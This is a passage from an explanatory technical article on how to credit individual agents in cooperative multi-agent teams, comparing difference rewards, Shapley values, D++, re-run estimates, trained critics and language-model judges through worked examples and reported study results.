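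If only Ana acts in a given turn, the average over her actions is the team's expected result just before she moves. Her advantage then equals a before-and-after score that uses success probability as the progress measure. This is why her action's advantage in the table above is 1/2, the same as the change in success probability found earlier. The two scores differ when agents act at the same time. COMA keeps the teammates' actual actions in the average it subtracts, while a success probability from the moment before also averages over what the teammates might have done, so their good or bad luck ends up in Ana's score.

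### One burner, two cooks

The comparisons disagree most clearly in two very small tasks. A lit burner is worth 1 to the team and an unlit one 0.

On one evening the gas is already on and each cook has a lighter. Ana lights the burner, and then Ben holds his lighter to it too. Either action would have been enough. On another evening the gas is off, and lighting the burner takes two actions: Ana opens the valve, and then Ben strikes the only lighter.

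| Comparison | Either is enough (Ana, Ben) | It takes both (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| with and without the action | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| before and after the action | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| own average, if each acts half the time | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| all orders of joining | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

If either cook's lighter is enough to light the burner, removing one cook's action leaves it lit, so both cooks' with-and-without scores are 0 even though at least one of them lit it. The same thing happens with Moghaddasi's fire crews, where a crew earns zero if it treats exactly the cells a teammate is treating, in the same way. If the burner needs both lighters, removing either action leaves it unlit, so each cook scores 1 and the scores add up to 2 for one burner.

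The guarantee about difference rewards covers only changes in an agent's own action while everyone else's stay fixed, so higher scores don't necessarily mean a better team. On the first evening, for example, Ana's score rises from 0 to 1 if Ben stays at home, although the burner is no better lit.

Before-and-after scores always add up to 1 here, but they depend on who went first. With two lighters, Ana gets the full 1 for being quicker. The scores can also give zero to a necessary first step. With one lighter and a closed valve, Ana scores 0 for opening the valve, because an open valve is worth nothing until there is a flame, and Ben gets the full 1 for finishing.

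The zero comes from the progress measure, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the end. A measure that gave half a point for an open valve would give each cook 1/2. Success probability helps too. If each cook does their part half the time, the chance of a lit burner is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 once the valve is open and 1 once Ben strikes the lighter, so Ana scores 1/4 and Ben 1/2. (The remaining 1/4 is what the team could expect before anyone moved.)

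### Every order of joining

The last row of the table is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. To compute it, we add the agents to the team one at a time, credit each with the value it adds on joining, and average over all possible orders. With two lighters, whoever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each cook averages 1/2 over the two orders. With one lighter and a closed valve, whoever joins last adds 1, and the average is again 1/2.

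For $n$ agents the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $C$ arrive before agent $i$. These orders do not depend on who acted first in the run.

*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) lists the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the value of the full team minus the value of no team. Two agents that would add the same to every group get the same share, and an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing. The difference rewards don't add up to the required total in either burner task, and the before-and-after method gives two equally useful cooks different scores.

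But the Shapley value is 1/2 for each cook on both evenings, and for some purposes that is a serious loss of information. A manager who wants to send one cook home can do so safely only on the evening with two lighters, and the with-and-without scores show which evening it is, unlike the Shapley values.

Computing the Shapley value requires knowing what every possible group of agents would have achieved. Li and colleagues estimate this by giving every agent outside the group a default action, so they still have to choose a default. They start from the full team and switch agents to their defaults, which gives the same average as adding agents to an empty group. The number of groups doubles with each extra agent, and a team of 20 has more than a million, so they draw random groups at every step and average over them. Their training method scores each sampled group with a critic instead of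 re-running the game, so the shares are only as accurate as the critic's predictions.

### Imaginary partners

Some tasks give no reward until several agents act together. In a standard test, a point of interest on Mars counts as explored only if, say, three rovers observe it at the same time. A rover that drives to the right place alone has a difference reward of 0, because the team's reward is 0 with or without it. It would get the same score for driving to the wrong place. The rovers get useful feedback only when three of them happen to observe the same place at the same time, which is rare.

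Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, changed the comparison. Instead of taking the rover away, they add copies of it. If $G(z)$ is the team's score in the situation $z$ and $z^{+n}$ is the same situation with $n$ copies of agent $i$ beside it, then

$$D^{++}_i(n) = \frac{G(z^{+n}) - G(z)}{n}.$$

Suppose the point is worth 1 and distance doesn't matter. For a lone rover, one copy changes nothing and two copies complete the observation, so the score is 1/2. If two rovers are there, a single copy is enough and each scores 1. Once three real rovers have arrived, copies add nothing, but the ordinary difference reward is 1. The method calculates both kinds of score and keeps the ordinary one when it is at least as high. Otherwise it adds copies one at a time until the score rises. A rover that goes to a promising place therefore gets some reward before any partner arrives.

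D++ provides this early guidance but loses the guarantee that difference rewards have, because the term it subtracts, $G(z)$, includes the agent's own action. Suppose two rovers are waiting for a third at a point worth 1, and nobody is at another point worth 10, which also takes three. If the third rover joins them, it scores 1 and earns the team 1. If it sits alone at the other point, it scores 10/2 = 5 and earns the team nothing. Sitting there helps the team only if partners eventually come, as they may if they are learning from the same kind of reward.

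Imagining copies of itself is also little use to a rover when a point needs rovers of different kinds. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer found that standard D++ failed to coordinate mixed teams. In their method, each rover learns which types of partner to imagine by drawing more often on those that produced a reward in the past, while still trying others. This did over 40% better than imagining partners at random, and it kept working with up to 15 types. Rahmattalabi and colleagues had reported that D++ beat both the shared reward and the difference reward in mixed teams too. The disagreement may come from the set-ups, since Rahmattalabi and colleagues evolved their rovers' controllers over generations, whereas Dixit and colleagues trained theirs by policy gradients on a different map. But Dixit and colleagues'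 result seems more plausible, because no number of identical rovers can meet a requirement for three different types.

### Why one number isn't enough

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) proved in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that, once agents interact, no formula that gives each agent one number can get every case right, at least if the numbers have to account for every group.

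Suppose each agent $i$ has a fixed contribution $\Delta_i$, and the contributions of any group must add up to that group's value:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i = v(S) \quad \text{for every group } S.$$

For a group of one, $\Delta_i$ must equal $v(\{i\})$, what the agent achieves alone. Every larger group must then be worth exactly the sum of what its members achieve alone. If any group is worth more or less than that, no such values of $\Delta_i$ exist.

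The burner is worth 1, but with the closed valve each cook alone achieves 0, so the two contributions would have to add up to both 0 and 1. With two lighters, each cook alone achieves 1, so the contributions would have to add up to both 2 and 1.

Ben-Gal and Tong show that the numbers exist exactly when no agent's usefulness depends on who else is there. In symbols, for any two agents $i$ and $j$ and any group $C$ that includes neither,

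$$v(C \cup \{j\}) - v(C) = v(C \cup \{i, j\}) - v(C \cup \{i\}).$$

Agent $j$ adds the same amount whether or not agent $i$ has already joined, so the two agents neither duplicate nor enhance each other's contributions.

Their way out is to let a contribution depend on who is already present. Let $\Delta_{i|S}$ be what agent $i$ contributes when the group $S$ is there, and require only that the contributions add up along every order in which a group could assemble. The answer is then unique:

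$$\Delta_{i|S} = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

For the proof, suppose the members of $S$ are lined up in any order, with agent $i$ at the end. The contributions along the whole line must add up to $v(S \cup \{i\})$, and those along the line without $i$ must add up to $v(S)$. The two sums share every term except the last, so $\Delta_{i|S} = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Conversely, if the contributions are these differences, each term's starting value cancels the previous term's final value, and the sum is the value of the whole group.

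For the valve, Ana contributes 0 when nobody else acts and 1 when Ben does. The scores that seemed to contradict each other all come from these contributions. The with-and-without score is her contribution when everyone else is present, the before-and-after score is her contribution when only those who have already acted are present, and the Shapley value is her average contribution over all orders. None of these scores is wrong, and the theorem doesn't rule out the Shapley value, because it only has to divide the value of the full team. An evaluator deciding whether to drop one agent needs the with-and-without score, while one dividing a bonus has better reason to use the Shapley value.

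The full list for a team of $n$ agents has $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ contributions, which is 4 for two cooks but 5,120 for ten. The list is unique only for a given $v$, so somebody still has to decide what a group "achieves on its own" when the rest of the team is missing.

### Taking an agent out or letting it answer again

Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways of making that decision. Under *removal*, the team continues without the missing agents, using what the remaining agents produced. Under *retention*, the evaluator keeps the outputs of the agents in the group and averages over what the others might have produced under their current policies.

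They illustrate removal with two language models that each answer a question. A router sends out agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's answer 20% of the time. If agent 1 is gone, the router always sends agent 2's answer. Suppose also that agent 1 gets this question right 60% of the time and that the router's odds don't depend on what the models write. A right answer is worth 1. Keeping agent 2's answer as it was, agent 1's score is:

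| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Removal | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 | +0.32 |
| right | wrong | +0.80 | +0.32 |
| wrong | right | −0.80 | −0.48 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | −0.48 |

In the top row, the team's expected reward is 1. Without agent 1 it would also be 1, so removal gives 0. If agent 1 answered again, the expected reward would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68, so retention gives 0.32.

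Removal measures whether having agent 1 in the pool helped, given what agent 2 wrote. Retention measures whether this answer was better than the ones agent 1 usually gives. Retention is generally closer to what an evaluator wants when scoring a single action, because removal can make two wrong answers both look harmless. Removal is the better guide when deciding whether to keep paying for agent 1.

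Removal also requires that the smaller team can still run. A router can choose among fewer answers, but a chain of planner, solver and critic may stop without the solver. Retention still works in that case. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses removal with the other agents held fixed and notes that it needs far fewer evaluations than a Shapley value. In training with removal, only the comparison with the full team is guaranteed to point a learner in the right direction.

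### A cheaper stand-in for the Shapley value

If the contributions are too many to compute, a natural question is how much is lost by computing only one per agent. Mahjoub and colleagues tested this with *Agent Importance*, which is the difference reward with "do nothing" as the default, averaged over the $T$ steps of an evaluation:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_t - r_t^{-i}\big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, and $r_t^{-i}$ is what it would have been if agent $i$ had done nothing in that step. The program copies the simulator once for each agent, runs the step in each copy with that agent idle, and compares the rewards. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. Computing the Shapley value took about two hours for a single step with 20 agents.

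They compared Agent Importance with the Shapley value in a foraging game, where agents can pick up food only if their combined skill is high enough, and in a simulated warehouse, where robots earn a reward for delivering shelves. With four agents in each, the correlation between the two measures was between about 0.98 and 1.00. Both also tracked the agents' true individual rewards, which the simulator records but the agents never receive. The Shapley value matched the ranking by those rewards more consistently. In another foraging test, with agents of skill 1, 2 and 3, Agent Importance ranked them in the right order.

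A correlation near 1 can hide large differences between the two measures' scores, because it ignores scale. When two foragers are both necessary for a piece of food, Agent Importance gives each the full reward and the Shapley value gives each half, so the scores correlate perfectly even though one is double the other. The measures differ in more than scale when two agents duplicate each other's work, but that rarely happens in these tasks, since two robots can't deliver the same shelf. In the burner task with two lighters, Agent Importance would be 0 for both cooks.

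The score also measures agents rather than individual actions. A robot that carries a shelf across the whole warehouse gets all its credit at the step when it delivers the shelf, so the score wouldn't help someone find the wasted steps in one trip. Averaged over many deliveries, it still shows which robots contribute most. Mahjoub and colleagues used it to investigate why one training method beat another at foraging, and found that the better method's agents contributed more evenly.

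For estimating Shapley values, "do nothing" seems to be a reasonable default despite its problems. Mahjoub and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, who replaced a missing agent's action with no action, a random action, or one copied from a teammate. Using no action gave the estimates closest to the true values.

### When later steps build on earlier ones

Most of these formulas were made for agents that act at the same time. Language-model agents often work in sequence, and then knowing which agents are in a group isn't enough to determine a value. In the test team in *COSAC* (2026), for example, four agents take turns answering a multiple-choice science question. Each agent's instructions include the full reasoning and answers of those who have already voted, along with a warning not to copy.

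Suppose an evaluator deletes the first agent's message to measure what it contributed. If she keeps the other three agents' messages unchanged, they still contain whatever those agents took from the first. If she has the three agents answer again, the gap itself disrupts their answers, which is the error Chen and colleagues found in scores based on deletion.

Ben-Gal and Tong handle this by dividing the work into layers. Each agent sees everything from earlier layers but not the output of other agents in its own layer. They define contributions within one layer, given the history up to that point, and let the later layers respond as they normally would. In a chain of planner, solver and critic, each layer has a single agent, so there are no teammates to condition on. Under retention, the planner's contribution is the team's expected reward given its actual plan, minus the expected reward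 before it wrote one, which is again the change in success probability. Similarly, Chen and colleagues restart the conversation from the same point with different messages, so that the later agents respond to each one.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) attributes contributions without re-running anything. It starts with the points that earned marks in the final answer and uses a language model to trace each one back through the log. At every stage, the model judges whether an agent introduced the content, passed it on or derived it from something earlier. These judgments form a graph of ideas in which each link belongs to the agent that made it. A program then uses the graph to work out which sets of agents were sufficient to produce each point.

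In their example, agent A supplies a background fact and B supplies a key piece of evidence. C rewrites B's evidence, D combines A's fact and B's evidence into a summary, and E writes the final point using B's evidence. The tracing may find two sufficient sets, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The program drops the larger set because B and E are enough. B and E each get half the credit, and A, C and D get none.

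To divide the credit in general, Jiang and colleagues write "this group is sufficient" as a sum of products. Let $x_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ is in the group and 0 if not. If it takes both A and B, the expression is $x_A x_B$, and each gets half of its coefficient of 1. If either is enough, the expression is

$$x_A + x_B - x_A x_B,$$

so each gets 1 for its own term minus half of the joint term, or 1/2. These are the Shapley values of the two burner tasks. Jiang and colleagues prove that their score equals the ordinary Shapley value whenever a group's value depends only on who is in it, the log shows everything relevant, and no agent's work hides another's.

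They tested this on 50 medical questions, with three agents working on separate parts of each answer. Their reference was the Shapley value computed from every group of agents.

| Method | Rank correlation with the reference | Total error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| every group | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| tracing one run | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
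| asking a model to judge the whole run | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |

Tracing did best of the three methods that need less computation, but removal did surprisingly poorly. Jiang and colleagues built the workflow so that the agents wouldn't interact, and by Ben-Gal and Tong's theorem, removing one agent should then give exactly the Shapley value. The agents must therefore have overlapped, or the grading must have been noisy. The errors they list suggest both, since they include marks that more than one agent's work could have earned and inconsistent judgments where the marking scheme was ambiguous. Overlap alone would put removal at a disadvantage, because it gives no credit for a mark that two agents each secured.

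Four more complicated workflows had no true contributions to compare against, so Jiang and colleagues corrupted each agent's output in turn and checked whether the final score dropped most for the agents with the highest shares. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong corruption, 0.61 for weak corruption, and 0.81 when agents were removed. The exceptions included agents that added little content but could ruin the result because of their position in the workflow.

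Such exceptions arise because the method measures which agents' material went into the answer, not whether the answer would have been worse without those agents. If E could easily have found the evidence without B's help, tracing the run still gives B half the credit, while rerunning the team without B would give B none.

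## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

A with-and-without score requires the result of a run that never took place. To estimate that result, an evaluator can restore the kitchen to the moment before Ana acts and continue the evening without her action (a re-run), train a model to predict the result (a critic), or have a language model estimate it from the log (a judge).

No true scores are available to check these estimates against, so the best check is a separate batch of re-runs, with many for each action. These re-runs are noisy too, so an estimate is unlikely to agree with them much better than another such batch would.

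### Re-running a conversation from the middle

A team that works only through text is easy to restore, because the evaluator just has to copy the text up to the right point. Chen and colleagues use this in C3, a method that scores one message at a time. Their main test team consists of two language models solving math problems. A Reasoner writes a plan, and an Actor reads the plan and writes the answer. C3 scores the Reasoner's plan in four steps:

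1. Restore the record to the moment before the Reasoner wrote anything.
2. Have the Reasoner write several alternative plans from that same record.
3. Insert one plan, let the Actor finish the problem, and check the answer. Do this several times for each plan.
4. Average each plan's results and subtract the average result of the other plans.

With $n$ plans, and $\hat{Q}_j$ for the average result of plan $j$, the score is

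$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k.$$

Suppose the Reasoner writes four plans and the Actor tries each one four times, getting 3, 2, 2 and 1 answers right. The best plan averages 0.75 and the other three average 0.42, so its score is +0.33. The worst plan scores −0.33 and the middle two score 0.

C3 estimates an agent's average result from a sample of its plans, because nobody can list every message a model might write. It compares each plan with the average of the others, since including the plan in its own baseline would shrink every score, by a quarter with four plans.

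### When a re-run is exact

Chen and colleagues call a re-run exact if chance is the only source of error, so that averaging enough re-runs brings the score as close to the true value as the evaluator likes. Whether a re-run is exact depends on what the record contains, and they distinguish three cases.

In the first case, the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. The Reasoner and the Actor meet this condition because they read only the problem, earlier messages and fixed instructions. A larger system would also have to record the results of its tools, the contents of its memory and every decision about which agent speaks next.

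In the second case, a random outcome is missing from the record, but the evaluator can draw it again with the right probabilities, for example by repeating a search that returns results in random order. The scores are still correct on average, though noisier.

The third case is hidden state, where something outside the record affects what happens next and the evaluator can't reproduce it. If an agent has already cancelled a customer's order, restoring the conversation doesn't restore the order. Similarly, restoring Ana and Ben's conversation wouldn't make a chopped tomato whole. More re-runs don't correct the resulting error, and Chen and colleagues recommend assuming hidden state unless someone can show that one of the other cases applies.

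Exact re-runs don't remove the error that comes from deleting a message instead of replacing it. Chen and colleagues measured that error on 150 math problems, using a team with a third agent that checks the answer. They compared the team's success rate after the Reasoner's usual plans with its success rate after no plan. On the 52 problems where the choice of plan mattered most, the absolute difference between the two rates averaged 0.20. The signed differences nearly cancelled across problems, with a mean of only +0.02, so averaging over many problems would hide the error. Some of the 0.20 must be noise, since each rate came from a small number of runs.

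### How noise depends on the budget

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the result when the team continues repeatedly from the same message. If an evaluator spends $B$ re-runs on one decision and divides them equally among $n$ alternatives, the noise in each score has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}.$$

When answers are either right or wrong, $\sigma^2$ is at most 1/4. In the example above, with four plans and 16 re-runs, the standard error can therefore be as high as 0.29, so the best plan's +0.33 could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 could take 533 re-runs for that one decision.

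The formula has no term for team size. Chen and colleagues checked it on six workflows with 2 to 10 messages, and the observed noise was always between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. But longer workflows have more messages to score. If an evaluator has eight re-runs to spread over five messages, some messages will have no alternative to compare with.

The formula also gives the least noise for $n = 2$, but two alternatives aren't necessarily the best choice, because they allow only one comparison and the other plan may be unusually good or bad.

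Longer workflows were harder to score for a different reason. Chen and colleagues wrote four alternatives to the opening message of each workflow and continued each alternative four times. They then split the continuations into halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The table gives the average rank correlation between the halves. Signal is the variance of the alternatives' true success rates, and noise is the variance of an average over four continuations.

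| Workflow | Messages | Agreement between halves | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two agents in a chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| three agents in a chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| two agents taking turns | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| five agents in a chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| ten agents in a chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

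The noise roughly doubles from the shortest workflow to the longest, while the signal shrinks to about a twenty-fifth of its size. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and the nine agents after it can make up for a poor restatement, so its alternative messages hardly differ in value. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because two agents taking turns over four messages did much better than three agents in a chain. The test covered only opening messages, and a later message in the same chain might be easier to score.

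The agreement between halves closely matches the correlation calculated from the last two columns. If $S$ is the signal and $N$ the noise, the expected correlation is $S/(S+2N)$, with a factor of 2 because each half has only two of the four continuations. By this formula, the ten-agent chain would need about a hundred continuations per alternative in each half to reach the two-agent chain's agreement. An evaluator who can run only a limited number of continuations should probably use them on the messages most likely to change the outcome.

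### A critic trained on the same runs

A trained critic needs no re-runs, so it would be the better choice if its scores were nearly as good. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic on the results of 400 decisions in the two-agent workflow, each with four plans and four continuations per plan. The critic read the record along with one plan and predicted how often that plan would succeed. They tested it on 100 new decisions against a reference of 16 fresh continuations per plan.

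On the 79 decisions where every method gave some ranking, the critic's rank correlation with the reference was 0.29. C3, using its own four continuations per plan, reached 0.69. Two separate sets of 16 continuations agreed with each other at 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest correlation this check could show.

The critic still did worse than C3 when trained on two and four times as many runs. The upper end of its 95% interval never rose above 0.45, while the lower end of C3's was 0.59. A larger critic with much more data might do better, since 1,600 plans is a small training set.

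Chen and colleagues also trained the two-agent team on C3's scores. With a limit of 512 tokens per message, the team solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. It solved 74.5% when trained with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, and 69.3% with MAPPO, which uses a critic. These results come from five training runs of each method.

That lead probably overstates the benefit of better scores. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the team solved 88.5% before any training, 88.9% after MAPPO and 89.5% after C3. The first test's shorter limit therefore accounts for much of its difficulty, and part of C3's gain there may come from learning to finish in time.

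C3 uses less computation because several answers share each plan. Two plans with four answers each require 10 messages, whereas eight separate runs of the two-agent team require 16. In the test with the longer limit, training with C3 used 120.0 million tokens, 37% fewer than MAPPO. With three agents, it used 32% fewer, and C3 again had the highest score on MATH500.

### Re-running a fire with the same luck

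Restoring a simulated world involves more state than restoring a conversation. FLARE, the wildfire simulator that Moghaddasi built to measure credit, can save and restore the fire, each crew's position, water and timers, and the state of the random number generator. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells for up to 100 steps. In each step, every crew chooses one of five moves and one of four suppression options, for 20 possible actions.

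Restoring the random number generator lets an evaluator compare two actions with the same random draws, a technique called *common random numbers*. Suppose a customer in Ana and Ben's kitchen will wait for some number of rounds between 1 and 10, each equally likely. If Ana puts the tomato down in round 3, the soup goes out in round 5 and the customer is still there with probability 0.6. If she waits, the soup goes out in round 6 and the probability is 0.5, so her action is worth 0.1.

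If the evaluator draws a new customer for each run, the difference between the two results has a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. In a fifth of the comparisons, her action even appears to have done harm, because the customer in that run happened to be impatient. With the same customer in both runs, the results differ only if the customer leaves after exactly 5 rounds. The variance is then 0.09, and her action never looks harmful. In general, for two results $G$ and $G'$,

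$$\text{Var}(G - G') = \text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(G') - 2\,\text{Cov}(G, G'),$$

and sharing the luck helps by making the covariance large.

The effect in FLARE was much bigger. Moghaddasi re-ran single steps with and without one crew's suppression, under an earlier version of the rules. The variance of the scores was 934 times larger with separate random draws than with shared draws, so an evaluator using separate draws would need about 934 times as many re-runs for the same precision. The factor was 677 when counting only cases where the suppression changed anything. Suppression can't increase burning in FLARE, yet 46.9% of the scores with separate draws were negative, compared with none of those with shared draws.

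### Training the fire crews

The crews' individual training rewards also came from these single-step re-runs. Moving brought no immediate reward, but the learning algorithm also counts later rewards, so a crew could still benefit from moving toward the fire.

Moghaddasi compared this with three alternatives: the shared reward, a local reward that counts how many cells a crew treats on or next to the fire, and the advantage computed by a critic like COMA's. Moghaddasi did eight training runs with each, then had the resulting teams fight the same 30 new fires. Lower burn scores are better.

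| Training signal | Burn score, standard rules | Burn score, changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| shared reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| local reward | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| re-run scores | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| critic | 27.0% | |

Under the changed rules, ground crews have to refill their water and can start a firebreak from burned ground. Re-run scores, which measure what a crew's work prevented, beat the shared and local rewards in all eight pairs of matched training runs under both sets of rules. They also beat the critic in all eight pairs under the standard rules. The local reward, which is given for working near the fire, achieved about a third of the improvement under the standard rules without any re-runs.

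The reward still covers only one step, so agents get no credit when their firebreak stops the fire ten steps later. In one fire that Moghaddasi examined closely, ground crews trained this way preferred to put water directly on the flames. Under earlier rules, a scripted strategy with full knowledge of the fire beat them in two of five scenarios, one with several fires at once and one with more aircraft. Re-running several steps might improve the firebreaks, but it would take more computation and probably add noise.

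Four of the critic's eight teams stopped learning because a cap on the numbers from which the crews compute their action probabilities froze their policies. But the frozen policies can't fully explain the critic's result. Removing the cap gave a burn score of 27.3%, and also training the critic on single-step re-runs of actions the crews hadn't taken gave 26.9%. Both scores were worse than that of teams trained alongside them on a shared reward.

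### Why a good predictor can give bad scores

Moghaddasi examined the four critics whose teams hadn't frozen. They were excellent by the usual test, explaining 91% to 95% of the variation in their team's results ($R^2$). To test their scores for individual actions, Moghaddasi took eight moments per critic and re-ran every one of each crew's 20 actions to the end of the fire 16 times, with shared random draws.

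The critics' typical error was 9 to 16 times the typical size of the re-run scores. At earlier moments with 64 re-runs per action, it was 20 to 42 times. The ratio rises with more re-runs because noise inflates the size of the re-run scores, and averaging removes some of that noise. Even the higher figures may therefore be too low.

A critic can have a high $R^2$ and still make such errors because most of the variation in results comes from the fires themselves. It can predict the result well from the size of the fire, but an action's score is the difference between two predictions for the *same* fire. For one critic with an $R^2$ of 0.95, the typical error in predicting the team's result was 0.0117, about eighty times the typical re-run score of 0.00014, so even a small fraction of that error can be larger than the score being estimated.

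The critics also learned only from actions that the crews had taken. Raising a critic's prediction for an untried action by $\lambda$ doesn't change the critic's error on the training data. But if the crew's policy chooses that action with probability $p$, the average that COMA subtracts rises by $p\lambda$, and the score of the action taken falls by the same amount. Accurate predictions for the actions taken therefore don't guarantee accurate scores, unless the critic also generalizes correctly to the other actions.

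Each of these critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.98 between crews. Untrained critics of the same design did the same, which suggests that training taught the critics almost nothing about which action suited which crew.

Scores that are too large don't necessarily harm training, because the learning algorithm rescales them in every batch. If every score were exactly twenty times too large, the effect would be the same as with correct scores. How the scores rank the actions matters more for training, and the re-runs could not show whether the critics ranked them correctly.

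The problem was noise in the re-runs. Moghaddasi divided the typical size of the re-run scores by their sampling error. Pure noise gives a ratio of 1, and a ratio of 1.41 means the real differences are as large as the noise. With 16 re-runs per action, the ratios were around 1. For the most promising critic, Moghaddasi used 256 re-runs per action, or 5,120 for each crew at each moment. The ratio rose to 2.0, but its 95% interval was 1.1 to 3.0, and the lower end fell short of the 1.41 threshold set in advance.

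Doing sixteen times as many re-runs only cuts the noise to a quarter, and many of the 20 actions have almost the same effect on a fire that will burn for dozens more steps. Using the same luck across re-runs also helps less over that many steps, probably because the crews soon face different situations and respond differently. The re-runs can therefore show that a critic's scores are far too large without showing which action was best.

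### Asking a judge to imagine it

A language model can estimate the missing result by reading the log, without training or a restored state. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with what happened when they removed agents. (This is not the group that studied early stopping.) They scored whole agents rather than single actions, but the model's task would be similar for an action.

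The teams had four or five specialists, all running on GPT-5.4, and worked on office tasks, document research, programming or crafting items in a Minecraft-like game. The specialists worked separately, talked to each other, took instructions from an orchestrator, or combined the last two. The researchers ran every possible subset of each team. A judge then estimated how each subset would have done, without any new runs.

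They measured agreement with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_C (v_C - \hat{v}_C)^2}{\sum_C (v_C - \bar{v})^2},$$

where $v_C$ is the real success rate of subset $C$, $\hat{v}_C$ the judge's estimate and $\bar{v}$ the average real success rate. A perfect judge gets 1, and one that gives the average for every subset gets 0. A negative value means that the judge did worse than that. In the crafting game, the results were:

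| Judge | Separate | Talking | Orchestrator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −1.05 | −2.03 | −11.93 | −0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.77 | −1.12 | −21.46 | −2.16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.38 | 0.78 | −15.61 | −2.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.90 | −10.21 | −39.48 | −7.79 |

The judges were wrong about 30% to 52% of individual crafting tasks, usually expecting a reduced team to succeed when it failed. If an evaluator subtracts such an estimate from the full team's real result, the missing agent will look less useful than it was. GPT-5.4 overestimated more than the smaller GPT-5-mini, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge. More elaborate prompts, including one that had the judge revise its first answer, didn't consistently help either.

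A very negative $R^2$ can be misleading, though, because it partly reflects how little the subsets differ. In teams with an orchestrator, the judges ranked the subsets roughly correctly, even though their estimates of the success rates were far off. Their rank correlation with the real results was between 0.67 and 0.80, compared with 0.76 to 0.86 between repeated real removals. In teams with both kinds of communication, the judges' rankings had little relation to the real ones, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.14.

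Judges did well where the log made the answer obvious. In the programming teams, only one agent, the Coder, could edit the program, so every subset without it failed. The judges predicted these failures when the agents worked separately, and their $R^2$ was between 0.79 and 0.96, but when the agents communicated, the judges began to predict success for teams without a Coder.

There is less evidence about single actions. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026, not the Zhang who wrote the survey of credit assignment) tested a judge on household tasks done by one agent. The judge scored every step −1, 0 or 1, and the median rank correlation with re-runs was 0.114. This is better than chance but very low, partly because each action was re-run only three times. With 16 re-runs, the correlation was 0.775, but ties meant Zhang could compute it for only 13 of 43 runs, and the interval extended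 down to 0. A judge's scores for single steps may be better than the first figure suggests, but they aren't reliable enough to use without a check.

The choice of judge can also affect the team's performance. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) used a judge's estimates of contribution to weight each agent's answer. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a much smaller model as the judge reduced one team's accuracy on grade-school math by 54%. The paper also reports that the judge's scores imitate Shapley values, but it bases this on the similar look of the resulting credibility curves, which is a much weaker test than comparing the scores one by one.

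### Saving on real runs

In the crafting game, running every subset of a team cost about $264 on average, while the judge's estimates cost less than $7. An evaluator can also save money by doing fewer real runs. Lu and colleagues found that leaving out one agent at a time identified the key agents about as well as methods that use many subsets, while using 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. In the crafting game, this method cost about $57. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with those from the Shapley value.

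The office team was an exception. Two of its agents had the same role and tools, so removing either one changed little, as with the two lighters. The correlation with the Shapley value on those tasks was only between 0.10 and 0.50.

The runs should also test the change the evaluator plans to make. Lu and colleagues wanted to pick one agent whose instructions were worth improving. Success after the improvement averaged 44.2% across the tasks when they chose the agent by the effect of removing it, and 48.0% when they tried each agent's improved instructions in turn and chose the agent with the largest gain. The two methods can pick different agents because an orchestrator that a team can't do without may already have good enough instructions.

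### Testing a set of scores

These studies suggest four tests an evaluator can run before trusting a set of action scores. All four require re-runs, but only on a sample of the actions.

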